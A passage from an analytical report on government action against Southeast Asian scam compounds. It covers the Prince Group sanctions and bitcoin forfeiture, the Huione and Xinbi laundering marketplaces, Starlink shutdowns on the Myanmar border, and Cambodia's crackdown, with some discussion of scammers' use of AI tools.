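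Stablecoins are more exposed because the company that issues a token can freeze it in any wallet. Haotian, for example, asked for payment in Tether. A designation therefore affects a crypto-based business mainly when the business tries to convert its tokens into ordinary money or when the issuer freezes them.

### The case against the Prince Group

On 14 October 2025, OFAC sanctioned 146 targets linked to the Prince Group and designated the group as a transnational criminal organization. Britain sanctioned Chen, his holding company and his key associates at the same time. A federal court in New York also unsealed an indictment charging him with conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. No court has tested these charges.

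According to the US Department of the Treasury, the Prince Group ran at least ten compounds in Cambodia with trafficked workers. Some belonged to Jin Bei, a hotel and casino company from which the group had tried to distance itself. The Cambodian government undermined that defence in June 2025, when it issued a press release describing Jin Bei Casino as the property of Chen's holding company, with Chen as chief executive. The government had no obvious reason to invent this, so the press release is good evidence of ownership, but it does not prove that Chen directed fraud at the casino.

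Of the 146 targets, 117 were affiliated businesses, mostly offshore shell companies with no apparent trade, so the total makes the action sound larger than it was. A shell company is easy to replace, and sanctioning one does little unless it holds something valuable. Some of the businesses were linked to real assets. One Prince Group company in Palau had a 99-year lease on an island, where it was developing a luxury resort.

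The Treasury gives few figures for losses. When the FBI broke up a money laundering network in New York in 2022, it identified 259 Americans who had lost $18 million to scammers at Jin Bei, an average of about $70,000 each. The Treasury describes this as a fraction of the total, which is plausible because the figure covers only one laundering network tied to one part of the group.

### Fifteen billion dollars in bitcoin

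The US Department of Justice also began a forfeiture case over $15 billion in bitcoin that it already held, the largest such case in its history, Asia Times reported. Because the case is against the bitcoin itself, the government can win without convicting Chen, but it must convince a court that the coins came from crime or that criminals used them to launder money.

Tracing the bitcoin to fraud may be difficult. The Treasury says that a Prince Group company in Laos mined bitcoin and sent large quantities to wallets that Chen controlled. Mining means running computers to earn newly issued coins. These coins have no previous owner, so investigators cannot trace a victim's payment into them as they could trace stolen money from wallet to wallet. They would have to show that money from fraud paid for the computers and electricity, or that Chen mixed the mined coins with criminal money. A victim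 claiming a share would have a similar problem.

The coins have also lost value. The four addresses that OFAC listed imply a price of about $111,500 per bitcoin in October 2025. A valuation from another case, reported in Yicai Global's *Tianjin Court to Hear USD5 Billion Crypto Asset Confiscation Case*, implies roughly $82,000 a year later. At that price, the $15 billion in coins would be worth about $11 billion.

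*US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026) reported the American total in late November. The Strike Force had restrained only a little over $1 billion by then, so most of the $17 billion must have come from elsewhere. The Prince Group's bitcoin is the obvious candidate. If so, the total is mostly one seizure from 2025, probably valued at an old bitcoin price.

In June 2026, the Treasury sanctioned 35 more targets linked to the group. Its *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans* reports that countries around the world had by then made arrests, and had seized property and frozen assets worth billions combined. It mentions no final judgment on the bitcoin.

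The main target in June was Hu Xiaowei, the group's alleged second-in-command. OFAC had already listed him in October under another name, Chen Xiao'er, and had since connected him to asset management firms in Hong Kong. One of those firms had received millions of dollars that investigators believe came from scam victims. One of his Hong Kong subordinates controlled 11 companies in Britain. OFAC had not listed any of the Hong Kong or British companies in October. Listing a network takes time, and between rounds its managers can move assets that OFAC has not yet found.

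### China has the man and America has the money

In January 2026, Cambodia stripped Chen of his citizenship and sent him to China. Chinese authorities have since added a charge of intentional injury, which could lead to the death penalty, according to *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026).

Both governments have a reasonable claim. The United States accuses Chen of defrauding Americans and moving the proceeds through its financial system. He was born in Fujian, China, and the Treasury links Jin Bei to the murder of a 25-year-old Chinese national in 2023. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* lists his nationality as Chinese and his citizenships as Cambodian, Cypriot and Vanuatuan, although the Treasury says he renounced Chinese citizenship. Removing his Cambodian citizenship probably made the transfer easier, because states are often reluctant to hand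 over their own citizens.

Cambodia's choice also suited its own officials. A trial in New York might have produced public evidence about who had protected the compounds, and Chen could have offered testimony in exchange for a shorter sentence. A Chinese court is much less likely to publish such evidence against a friendly government. This may have influenced the decision, but that is an inference.

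The United States is unlikely to try Chen, because it has no extradition treaty with China and American courts do not normally start a trial without the defendant. The forfeiture case can continue without him because it concerns the coins. In its June announcement, the Treasury credited Japanese, Australian and British authorities with helping the American campaign, but not Chinese or Cambodian ones.

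American investigators have the financial records, and the Chinese police can question Chen. Both would benefit from exchanging evidence, but the death penalty makes that harder, because many countries that have abolished it refuse to supply evidence that could lead to an execution. Governments seem able to cooperate on freezing a suspect's money even when they compete for the suspect, but that cooperation may end when they have to decide who keeps the money.

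That dispute might resemble the case of Qian Zhimin, who is in prison in Britain for laundering cryptocurrency. Prosecutors in Tianjin accuse her of a fund-raising fraud, and in October 2026 a court there accepted their request to confiscate more than $5 billion in assets, including nearly 62,000 bitcoin that British police had seized, Yicai Global reported. China could make a similar claim to the Prince Group's bitcoin on behalf of Chinese victims, though it would have to persuade an American court or the American government to honour it.

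### How Huione lost its banks

The Treasury acted against Huione under section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which lets FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes office, declare a foreign institution a "primary money laundering concern." The final rule of October 2025 forbids American financial institutions to hold correspondent accounts for Huione and requires them to take reasonable steps to reject payments involving Huione that come through other foreign banks. Unlike a sanctions designation, the rule does not freeze Huione's property.

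FinCEN found that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion in illicit money between August 2021 and January 2025. Its announcement itemises only $373 million of this, about 9 percent: $300 million from various online scams, $37 million from North Korean hacking and $36 million from cryptocurrency investment scams. The rule itself may document the rest well, but the announcement gives little idea of how much came from scam compounds.

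Asia Times puts Huione's total cryptocurrency inflows at more than $98 billion over four and a half years, or about $1.8 billion a month. The $4 billion in proven illicit money is about 4 percent of that, though the two figures cover slightly different periods. Some of the remaining traffic was probably legitimate, since Huione also ran an ordinary payment business. But the 4 percent is a minimum, because tracing misses unidentified wallets.

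The group's marketplace, Huione Guarantee, operated largely through Telegram channels. IRS's *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group* (2026) says the channels' subjects included stolen card and identity data, procuring people for trafficking, and help with laundering the proceeds of romance scams. Telegram banned the channels in May 2025, the month FinCEN proposed its rule, and the marketplace announced that it was closing.

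Huione survived the final rule. Eight months later, in June 2026, the Justice Department seized a cloud computing account that hosted the systems of several Huione subsidiaries. The rule applied only to banks and other financial institutions, so a cloud provider could keep Huione as a customer without violating it. Google's investigators were among those who helped with the seizure. On the same day, FinCEN proposed extending the rule to H-Pay Service, which it considers part of Huione, and to any successor.

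### The trade moves to Tudou and Xinbi

Merchants who had sold through Huione Guarantee needed another marketplace that buyers trusted. Many moved to Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione had bought a stake, and to Xinbi Guarantee, an independent rival. Public trading on Tudou effectively stopped around December 2025, so it served as a replacement for only about seven months.

The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (September 2026) confirms the move to Xinbi. It describes Xinbi as offering services substantially similar to Huione's to an overlapping group of customers. Xinbi had processed the equivalent of more than $24 billion since it began in about 2022, an average of perhaps $450 million a month. It had over 650,000 users, according to Gulf News' *New US cybercrime unit aids crackdown on global crypto fraud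 rings*.

| Business | Volume | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huione Group | Over $98 billion | Four and a half years to October 2025 | All cryptocurrency inflows, including the payment service |
| Tudou Guarantee | No official figure | Closed to public trading around December 2025 | |
| Xinbi Guarantee | Up to $21 billion | To spring 2026 | Researchers' estimate of transactions |
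| Xinbi Guarantee | Over $24 billion | About 2022 to September 2026 | Cryptocurrency and ordinary money |

These totals don't show whether the trade shrank when it moved. The Huione figure covers a whole financial group, while Xinbi's covers mainly a marketplace. The earlier Xinbi figure comes from researchers cited by 404 Media, and the later one from the Treasury, which also counted ordinary money. The difference between them, an apparent $3 billion in a few months, would be faster than Xinbi's average but may partly reflect the different counting. Monthly volumes for each marketplace, calculated the same way, would show whether the trade shrank.

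Xinbi also prepared for being shut down. Around June 2025, soon after Telegram banned Huione Guarantee, Xinbi began moving merchants to SafeW, an encrypted messaging app from a Singapore company. It also launched XinbiPay, a wallet developed by the Cambodian company Anwen. The app and wallet made Xinbi less dependent on Telegram.

Britain sanctioned Xinbi on 26 March 2026. On 9 September, the United States designated Xinbi, SafeW Technology and Anwen, took down Xinbi's Telegram channels and restrained $52 million in cryptocurrency, which is less than four days of Xinbi's average trade. The gap of more than five months gave Xinbi time to move its money and merchants, though it is unclear how much of that time it used.

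### Has any government designated a seller of AI tools?

Sellers of AI tools also used these marketplaces, including Haotian, which sold through Huione's. The Treasury lists technology among the goods that Xinbi's merchants supply to scam operators. When a marketplace closes, a seller loses access to its escrow service and some of its reputation, but Haotian kept selling after Huione Guarantee closed.

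No government appears to have designated a company for selling AI tools to scam compounds. The table shows the main American and British actions against the scam industry, except those against the Myanmar militias.

| Date | Designated | By | Alleged role |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Ly Yong Phat, his L.Y.P. Group and four hotels and resorts | US | Cambodian tycoon and his properties |
| May 2025 | Funnull Technology | US | Computer infrastructure |
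| October 2025 | Prince Group | US and UK | Compounds and money laundering |
| March 2026 | Xinbi Guarantee | UK | Marketplace |
| April 2026 | Senator Kok An, businessman Rithy Raksmei and associates | US | Compounds in Cambodia |
| June 2026 | 35 more Prince Group targets | US | Managers, investors and front companies |
| September 2026 | Xinbi, SafeW Technology and Anwen | US | Marketplace, messaging app and wallet |

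Funnull, SafeW and Anwen are the closest cases, since all three sold technology, but OFAC did not list any of them for AI. Their cases show that OFAC could sanction a company such as Haotian or KT. It designated SafeW and Anwen for giving Xinbi "financial, material, or technological support" or goods and services. Similar reasoning could apply to a firm that supplies software to the Prince Group.

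Designation may also be easier than prosecution because OFAC does not need a conviction. Erin West, a former prosecutor who founded the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock, told 404 Media that a prosecutor has to prove that a software seller knew its customers were scammers or deliberately ignored it (quoted in Chongluadao's *Discover the real-time deepfake software China is behind global scams* (2026), a translation of 404 Media's investigation). The main objection to using designations widely is that, without the need for a conviction, OFAC could list a legitimate software company by mistake, and the company would have to petition for removal while its customers and banks were already leaving.

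If OFAC designated an AI reseller such as KT, every American provider would have to refuse it at once, including hosting services such as Azure, whereas an OpenAI account ban leaves Google free to keep serving it. KT could still use the German translator DeepL and South Korea's Papago, although both might drop it for the same reasons that foreign banks comply with U.S. sanctions. It could also turn to Chinese models or run an open-weight model itself.

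The practical obstacle is identifying the reseller. C4ADS could not find KT's supposed company in Singapore's register, and OpenAI may know the reseller under another name. OFAC would have to publish the websites, wallets and aliases behind the brand, as it did with Chen's bitcoin addresses, and the providers would have to match them to their customers.

### The Strike Force's cases

The Justice Department launched the Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025, bringing together prosecutors, the FBI and the Secret Service. The strike force's best-documented criminal case is against two Chinese nationals, Huang Xingshan and Jiang Wen Jie. The US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* (April 2026) accuses them of managing the Shunda compound in Myanmar. Huang allegedly took part in beating workers, and a scammer Jiang supervised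 took more than $3 million from one American.

Investigators obtained the evidence because a rebel army seized Shunda in November 2025. The FBI then sent agents to Thailand, who searched thousands of phones and hard drives with the Thai police and interviewed dozens of former workers.

Huang and Jiang had meanwhile moved to a compound in Cambodia and tried to continue the same fraud. Early in 2026 they decided to return to Myanmar through Thailand, where police arrested them on immigration charges. Mathieson and Heijmans reported in *US charges two Chinese nationals over Myanmar crypto scam hub* that they were still in Thai custody in late April. If China also asks for them, Thailand may face the same choice Cambodia faced with Chen.

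The April announcement also reported that the authorities had restrained more than $700 million in cryptocurrency. This is a running total from many cases across the United States, and nothing in the announcement ties it to Huang or Jiang, although 404 Media's article presents it as part of the same investigation. Restraining money stops its owner from moving it, but a court still has to order forfeiture before the government can return any of it to victims.

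The total restrained was over $400 million at the Strike Force's launch, according to Willkie (2025), and $938 million on 9 September 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (2026). Alaska Native News' *Scam Center Strike Force Expands Reach to Target Global Crime Syndicates* (2026) reported that it had passed $1 billion by late October. The first $400 million evidently includes earlier work, so the Strike Force added about $600 million in its first year, or roughly $50 million a month. The Treasury estimates that Americans lose at least $10 billion a year to Southeast Asian operations, or more than $800 million a month. The monthly amount restrained is about 6 percent of that, a real loss to the launderers but one they can probably absorb.

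Criminal groups can replace seized websites more easily than seized money. The Strike Force seized 503 fake investment sites in April. It also seized a site linked to the Tai Chang compound that had replaced one seized earlier.

The Strike Force seized a Telegram recruitment channel with more than 6,000 followers that advertised jobs at a Cambodian compound for people with American accents, sometimes specifically for attractive women. The workers impersonated banks and the New York police by phone. The ads are a small clue about AI use, because the recruiters would have had less reason to ask for American accents if voice software could reliably give one to any worker. They may have advertised before adopting such software, or found that callers also need to understand fast American speech.

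In May 2026, the Strike Force invited companies to Washington for a "Disruption Week" and gave them information about specific targets. They disrupted more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts but froze only $3.8 million, according to the IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026). Apple, Coinbase, Google, Meta and Microsoft took part. The published list of participants, which may be incomplete, does not include OpenAI or Anthropic. Records like those OpenAI found from Poipet could have helped the companies that took part.

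The Justice Department's largest figures cover much more than scam compounds. The department's *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers, Targeting Over 800 Defendants* (2026) counts over 400 cases since March. These include telephone scams run from a prison in Georgia, as Markovic notes, so the defendants are not all from Cambodia or Myanmar.

### The effect on revenue

No government has published data showing that the compounds' revenue has fallen. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, up 24 percent from $5.8 billion in 2024. That increase is weak evidence of the new campaign's effect, because the Prince Group designation came in October and the Strike Force started in November. Figures for 2026 will be more useful, though they will also depend on how many victims report their losses.

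Bruno wrote in May 2026 that the networks could still take tens of billions of dollars a year with little disruption, which he attributed to cryptocurrency laundering and the ease of moving to another country. His judgment is reasonable, but he does not compare revenue before and after the sanctions. The Prince Group may well have lost heavily while its competitors gained its workers and customers.

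The clearest estimate of money saved comes from Operation Level Up, an FBI and Secret Service programme that contacts people while they are being scammed. Between January 2024 and March 2026 it notified 8,935 victims, 77 percent of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The agencies estimate that the warnings saved $562.7 million, or about $63,000 per person. That estimate relies on guesses about how much more each victim would have paid, and some might have stopped on their own. Even if the true figure is half as large, the programme kept about $280 million from scammers, with no need to trace the money or recover it in court.

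## The Myanmar border: raids, power cuts and Starlink

Since February 2025, governments have cut power and internet lines on Myanmar's border with Thailand, raided scam compounds and demolished buildings. SpaceX has switched off thousands of Starlink satellite internet terminals. Most of this has happened around Myawaddy, a trading town on the Moei River opposite Mae Sot in Thailand. About 30 compounds stand near the river, including KK Park south of the town and Shwe Kokko to the north.

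### Who holds the ground

Two militias allied with Myanmar's army protect most of these compounds. The Karen National Army (KNA) is based in Shwe Kokko and protects KK Park. The Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA) holds territory further south, including the Tai Chang and Deko Park compounds and the border town of Payathonzu. The Karen National Union (KNU), despite its similar name, is a rebel group that fights the army.

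The militias support the army in the civil war and reportedly give it a share of their money. Di Girolamo (2025), an analyst at C4ADS, reports that the KNA gives the army about half of the $192 million it earns from scams in Shwe Kokko. If that is right, the generals would lose roughly $96 million and an ally by closing the town.

Di Girolamo's own evidence is about contacts, not payments. He used location data that phone apps collect for advertisers to look for phones that had been in both one of four compounds and the government quarter of the capital, Naypyidaw, during 2024. He found seven, six of which had been in Shwe Kokko. The seventh had been in KK Park and the Presidential Palace. Such data miss most phones, so the real number is probably higher. But nobody knows who carried these seven, and an official negotiating with the militia would produce the same location data as one collecting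 a bribe.

The KNA announced in early 2024 that it had stopped working with the army, but that April it helped the army keep Myawaddy out of rebel hands.

The United States designated the KNA in May 2025, accusing it of leasing land to criminal syndicates and guarding KK Park. In September it sanctioned nine people and companies connected to Shwe Kokko and its builder, She Zhijiang, and in November it designated the DKBA.

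### Thailand's cuts and the rebuilding

The compounds used to get much of their electricity and internet from Thailand, through cross-border cables and Thai phone masts. In February 2025 Thailand cut electricity, internet and fuel supplies to five border areas. It acted under pressure from China, where the abduction of the actor Wang Xing had caused an outcry.

China, Thailand and Myanmar also pressed the militias, which released about 7,000 people. The news agency AFP interviewed one of them, a Chinese villager it calls Sun, whom traffickers had sold from compound to compound because a deformed finger slowed his typing. On 12 February an armed group drove him and dozens of others in pickup trucks to a militia camp, and within hours he was in Thailand. A senior Thai police official estimated that up to 100,000 people might still be in the compounds. The militias helped round up the workers,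 so they could probably choose whom to release.

By October 2025, AFP had found that the compounds were bigger than before. Satellite images showed that builders had returned to several within weeks, KK Park had a new section, and at least five new ferry crossings connected the compounds to the Thai bank. C4ADS separately found construction or expansion since January at 14 of the 21 compounds it examined, along with some new solar panels.

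The compounds had also replaced their internet connections. AFP's photographs show nearly 80 Starlink dishes on one roof in KK Park. Starlink has no licence in Myanmar, and before February 2025 it had too little traffic to appear in the rankings of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry. From July to October it was the country's largest provider.

Scammers account for only part of that rise, because the army has cut phone and internet services in more than 40 percent of Myanmar's townships and many civilians use Starlink too. Phone data from International Justice Mission (IJM), an anti-trafficking charity, are better evidence about the compounds. The Stimson Center's *Lifeline or Liability?* reports that these data show 2,492 Starlink connections at eight compounds in April 2025, more than double the number a year earlier. Some of that growth probably came before the Thai cuts,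 since Starlink was already common in the compounds by February.

### The raid on KK Park

Myanmar's state media announced the army's raid on KK Park on 20 October 2025, and weeks of demolition followed. By 13 December officials claimed to have demolished 413 buildings and promised to clear the other 222. *Myanmar has declared a 'zero tolerance' policy for cyberscams* (Kinetz, 2025) compared such claims with an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, a British non-profit, which found that the first wave of demolition had flattened 31 structures and partly damaged at least 78. The official total covers a longer period, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. But most of KK Park's buildings still appeared wholly or partly intact on 4 December, nine days before officials gave their figure.

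The raid did empty KK Park. An IJM analyst who reviewed the images thought that nobody could restart there at the same scale, but did not know whether the work would move elsewhere. Much of it evidently did. The Thai military counted about 1,500 workers who left through official channels, out of a workforce in the tens of thousands. One Filipina told Kinetz that her company had taken dozens of staff, their computers and the Wi-Fi equipment to a nearby compound to resume a gold investment scam aimed at older American men. Researchers call this kind of relocation after enforcement "displacement".

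The army also appears to have destroyed evidence. State television showed a steamroller crushing rows of scammers' computers. When the KNU stormed the Shunda compound a month later, it collected 604 phones, along with computers and bank cards, and gave them to the Thai authorities. A Myanmar government newspaper denied that the army was destroying evidence and said it would publish material "as appropriate". Until it does, researchers studying AI in the compounds have no access to what was on the crushed machines, which may have included chat histories and the software of resellers such as KT.

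SpaceX announced the same week that it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals in Myanmar. At least two compounds, Hengsheng Park 4 and Deko Park, still had Starlink service. A worker at Hengsheng Park 4 said that three of his company's terminals had stopped working but a fourth still worked. Kinetz gave SpaceX the locations of both compounds and received no reply.

### New compounds and their connections

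In June 2026 the Associated Press published three findings based on IJM's data. They measure different things.

| Finding | Data | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US-registered companies carried one in five connections | 202,013 connections by devices at Tai Chang, Deko Park, KK Park and a new site near Hpakalu | Several intervals between February 2025 and January 2026 |
| At least 25 new compounds | Satellite images that AP checked | After the October 2025 crackdown |
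| At least 13 of the 25 used Starlink | A sample of device activity at the new sites | 1 March to 1 June 2026 |

The connection data came from the advertising industry. Each record gave a device's position and its IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. AP used a database to identify the company that held each address. It removed records that a security firm had linked to advertising fraud, though some fraudulent records may remain. The data cover only devices that share their location, so they miss much of the compounds' equipment.

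The "one in five" figure is a share of records. A phone that often opens an advertising-supported app produces many more records than one that doesn't, so the American companies' share of devices or traffic may be higher or lower. AP named Cogent Communications, AT&T, DigitalOcean and Oracle among the American companies, but it is unclear whether it also counted Starlink.

DigitalOcean and Oracle rent out servers, so a phone in Myanmar that appears under one of their addresses has probably connected through a VPN or similar relay on a rented server. AP warns, however, that the data can't prove which service a device was using. Of the 34 insiders who told Gressel and colleagues about ChatGPT, 30 reached it through a VPN. Some of the connections that AP attributed to American carriers may therefore have come from workers using a chatbot.

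The count of new compounds is firmer, though a few may predate the crackdown. AP's news story describes at least 25 compounds built since then, but its note on methods describes sites that have appeared or grown significantly. The count of 13 sites using Starlink is a minimum, because a site where no sampled phone used the service may still have had a terminal. IJM also found that some devices active in KK Park shortly before the raid were at Hpakalu in January 2026, which is unusually direct evidence of displacement.

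### What a carrier can see

An internet carrier can normally see which address a device contacts, when, and how much data passes. It can't read the messages, because websites and messaging apps encrypt nearly all of them. AT&T might be able to tell that somebody had connected to OpenAI, but it couldn't read the request. If the worker used a VPN, a carrier between the worker and the VPN would see the VPN server's address instead of OpenAI's.

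The carriers made the same point to the Associated Press (AP) and said this protects their users' privacy. All of them said they respond to valid abuse reports and cooperate with the police, but none would discuss specific customers. Several said they had acted on AP's information. Oracle said it was "diligently working with law enforcement", and the Finnish company UpCloud said it had reviewed how it assesses risk.

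The carriers are right that they can't identify a romance scam by its content, and it would be alarming if they could, but they don't need the content to follow up a lead. AP gave each company the places and times of the connections, and a server company could use these to work out which customer had rented the machine. If that customer were a VPN business with thousands of lawful users, closing its account would cut them all off. The server company could still pass the lead on to the VPN business.

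Starlink is better placed than the others because it knows roughly where each terminal is and which account pays for it. It did not answer AP's detailed questions. The Stimson Center proposes that Starlink work with groups such as IJM to identify compounds and regularly disable the terminals inside them. This seems the most practical available measure because nobody would have to read any messages. Its main weakness is that somebody has to keep the list of compounds current as operators move and smuggle in new terminals.

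### Why the connection matters for AI

A compound that uses ChatGPT, or an open-weight model on a hosting company's servers, loses the model when its internet connection fails. A compound that runs a model on its own computers keeps it but gains very little, because the workers still have to reach their targets, and the targets have to reach the fake trading site. Likewise, a face swap runs on the performer's own machine but is useless without a call. A complete cut-off therefore stops the fraud whichever model the compound uses. No AI company can do the same by closing accounts.

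A slow connection is much less of an obstacle. The 5,000 replies a day in the earlier price comparison involve about 15 million tokens, or roughly 60 megabytes of text, which averages about 11 kilobits a second over a 12-hour shift. A video call of modest quality needs roughly a hundred times as much. Poor service would therefore disrupt face-swapped calls long before it disrupted translation or drafting. One overlooked terminal, like the fourth one at Hengsheng Park, could probably support chatbot use by a whole floor of typists.

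### From Disruption Week to the roaming limit

SpaceX was among the companies at the Strike Force's "Disruption Week" in May 2026, but it is unclear how many Starlink terminals the action disrupted. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies and Law Enforcement Join Forces* (2026) lists "thousands of Starlink kits" among the assets disrupted. A more detailed passage says that Starlink "continued to build on" earlier efforts, so the figure may include the 2,500 terminals from October. The Justice Department's announcement gives no number of terminals. The accounts also differ on arrests, with Meta reporting 63 and the Justice Department seven in Thailand. AP's device data end on 1 June, too soon to show whether the action reduced Starlink use at the new compounds.

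On 2 July SpaceX took a much broader step and began restricting terminals used outside the country where they were registered, according to Burma News International's *Users Along Thailand-Myanmar Border Fear Isolation as SpaceX Restricts Starlink Internet Access*. Such terminals now go offline after 30 days. Starlink has no licence in Myanmar, so almost every terminal there was registered in another country, such as Indonesia or Malaysia.

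The limit did affect the compounds. A resident said a connection could now barely support two phones, and operators in DKBA territory had been paying 100,000 to 300,000 baht for terminals that normally cost around 30,000. Burma News International's *Border Scam Centers Switch to Cable Internet as Starlink Signal Fails* reported in August that the compounds had gone back to fibre-optic cable, which ran from Myawaddy past the DKBA's headquarters to the new sites at the foot of Mount Mulayit. Operators with the militia's consent can lay cable even in a war zone. The cable may have crossed Thai territory, but the reporters could not confirm this.

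Civilians had fewer alternatives. Athan, a group that campaigns for free expression in Myanmar, estimated that more than 20 percent of the country's Starlink devices lost service between June and October. On 7 November the military bombed a school and the houses around it in a village in Sagaing Region, killing 11 people, including four children. In Radio Free Asia's *No internet, no advance warning* (2026), a resident said that resistance forces had known of the attack, but their warning did not arrive in time because the village had no Starlink connection. A month earlier, people in another village had received a warning, cleared the area and suffered no casualties. One resident's account can't prove that a working terminal would have saved the 11, but it describes how people in these areas use Starlink to get warnings of attacks.

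DVB's *Satellite internet blackout in Rakhine State as 120 Starlink terminals go offline* (2026) reports that more than 120 terminals have gone offline since 18 November in Arakan (Rakhine) State, far from the Thai border. A coalition of 255 civil society groups has warned that the shutdowns affect more than 13 million people. The groups have a reason to prefer a large figure, but even a fraction of it would far exceed the number of people in the compounds.

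SpaceX told account holders that it was enforcing its roaming terms, and it has applied similar limits in other countries. Experts cited by Burma News International thought scams and lobbying by Myanmar's military government had both contributed to the tightening in Myanmar. The limit cut off civilians across the country, while the compounds near Mount Mulayit obtained cable. The more targeted action in October 2025 missed some terminals but spared far more civilians. Repeating it every few weeks with updated locations would probably hurt the compounds more.

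### Whether sanctions changed the militias' conduct

There is little evidence that the sanctions changed the militias' behaviour. Construction in Shwe Kokko was still under way when AFP published its investigation, five months after the KNA's designation. In September 2026, Burma News International's *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border* reported that the KNA was renting vehicles and providing armed escorts to move scam operators out of the town every day.

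Other operators went to Payathonzu, about 144 miles south of Myawaddy. DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026) reports that soldiers, the KNA and the DKBA collected at least 100,000 baht (about $3,000) per Chinese passenger at three checkpoints along the way. If a worker brings in $350 a day, as USIP assumes, the compound would recover the payment in nine days. Karen News' *Scam Relocation Services Emerge Along Thai-Karen Border as Human Trafficking Continues* (2026) describes junior members of the army's Karen allies allegedly selling transport.

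Both militias deny protecting or taking part in the fraud. Much of the local reporting comes from one newsroom, the Karen Information Center, and relies on unnamed residents, so it should count as one source rather than several. DVB's reporting on the checkpoints makes the general account more credible.

Sanctions have limited effect here because a militia that collects rent and tolls in baht hardly needs an American bank. The Prince Group, with its hotels, bank and foreign companies, had far more to lose. The KNA's designation does not automatically cover its tenants, since a fraud company that only rents a building from the militia is not the militia's property. Designations may still help indirectly, by identifying for American companies which landlords to avoid and giving investigators such as AP a reason to ask about traffic from the landlords' compounds.

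The KNA has made some concessions in Shwe Kokko. State media claimed that by 8 November 2026 demolition teams had destroyed 90 percent of the six-storey buildings used for gambling and fraud there, and 30 percent of the five-storey ones, but did not give the number of either. A militia that allows this at its own headquarters is under real pressure. But China and the army have also been pressing it, so the demolitions are weak evidence for the effect of American sanctions. The operators' moves also have mixed causes. Some left the Myawaddy area in July after the army warned the DKBA's leaders. Others moved in September because of heavy fighting nearby, which Burma News International's *Cyber Scam Operations Relocate to DKBA-Controlled Territory Amid Escalating Border Clashes* describes.

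The most recent raids took place on 27 November 2026. Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Raids Scam Compounds in Myawaddy* (2026) reports that soldiers, police and immigration officials entered three casinos in a KNA-controlled area of Myawaddy and detained more than 150 workers. Thai forces arrested another 41 people who had crossed the river.

The troops went in during the afternoon, but a cargo worker said the Thais had made their arrests by midday. If both times are right, people were fleeing before the raid began, which would fit survivors' accounts of operators knowing about raids in advance. Thai forces had also tightened their checkpoints that morning, so they too may have known. An eyewitness saw the army drive the detainees to the liaison office of the KNA, the militia accused of protecting the compounds, which would have given it access to the witnesses.

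## Cambodia's crackdown and where the operators went

Cambodia's government can send in the police to close scam compounds, whereas Myanmar's army needs a militia's consent to close most of those on its border. Cambodia began a national campaign against scam operations in July 2025 and announced in August 2026 that no compounds remained. Many large sites have emptied, but operators have moved into hotels, flats and other countries, sometimes with the same equipment. The police have arrested few of the powerful Cambodians whom the United States links to the scam industry.

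### Pressure from Washington, Beijing and Bangkok

Prime Minister Hun Manet signed a nine-point order against online scams on 4 July 2025. It gave tasks to the police, provincial officials, the courts and the gambling regulator, and threatened to transfer or dismiss officials who did not carry them out. Amnesty International's *Falling Through the Cracks* (2026), which examines the campaign's first ten months, notes that the order mentioned human trafficking only once and did not explain how victims would get support.

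Foreign governments soon pressed Cambodia to do more. A young South Korean man died in Kampot province that summer, probably after being tortured, and his death caused an outcry at home. In October the United States indicted Chen Zhi, and in January Cambodia sent him to China. Chinese police then offered lighter punishment to fugitives from his alleged network who surrendered by 15 February. In April Cambodia handed over Li Xiong, a former chairman of Huione's payment service, at China's request.

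Thai and Cambodian troops fought along the border in 2025. The October and December ceasefires both required the removal of scam compounds before the two countries could resume joint management of the border. In December, Thailand bombed compounds at O'Smach, a Cambodian border town, and occupied the area. Thailand's military said Cambodian forces had been launching attacks from there.

Cambodia's first raids came three months before the American indictment, so the indictment did not start the campaign, though foreign pressure probably intensified it. *Cambodia crackdown closes almost 190 scam centres*, a February 2026 Reuters report in the Otago Daily Times, dates the campaign from late 2025, after the indictment. Amnesty documented mass escapes or releases at 16 compounds, mostly between December and April. Thai air strikes, Chinese arrests and Cambodian raids overlapped in those months,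 so it is hard to say which emptied a particular site.

### What the official totals count

Cambodia has published running totals but, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026), has not provided a full list of the sites it raided. Amnesty collected most of the early totals, and later ones appear in AsiaOne's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026), Bloomberg's *Hun Manet vows to make Cambodia ‘not worth staying’ for scammers* (2026) and Euronews' *Cambodia shuts over 700 cyberscam locations over past year, government says* (2026).

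| Date of claim | Sites | Suspects | Deported | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | Nearly 140 raided | Over 3,000 arrested | | Amnesty International |
| December 2025 | 118 raided | 4,983 arrested | 4,039 | Amnesty International |
| February 2026 | About 190 sealed | 173 senior figures arrested | 11,000 | Otago Daily Times |
| April 2026 | Over 250 "cases" | 1,089 before the courts | 13,039 | Amnesty International |
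| June 2026 | | Nearly 1,500 charged | Nearly 19,000 | AsiaOne |
| July 2026 | Over 670 shut | | | Bloomberg |
| August 2026 | Over 700 cleared | Nearly 30,000 arrested | 58,266 | Euronews |

These totals cannot all count the same thing, since the number of raided sites is lower for December than for July. In the same week in February, the Khmer Times reported more than 110,000 deportations and Reuters reported 11,000. The larger number may be an error or include people who left without being deported.

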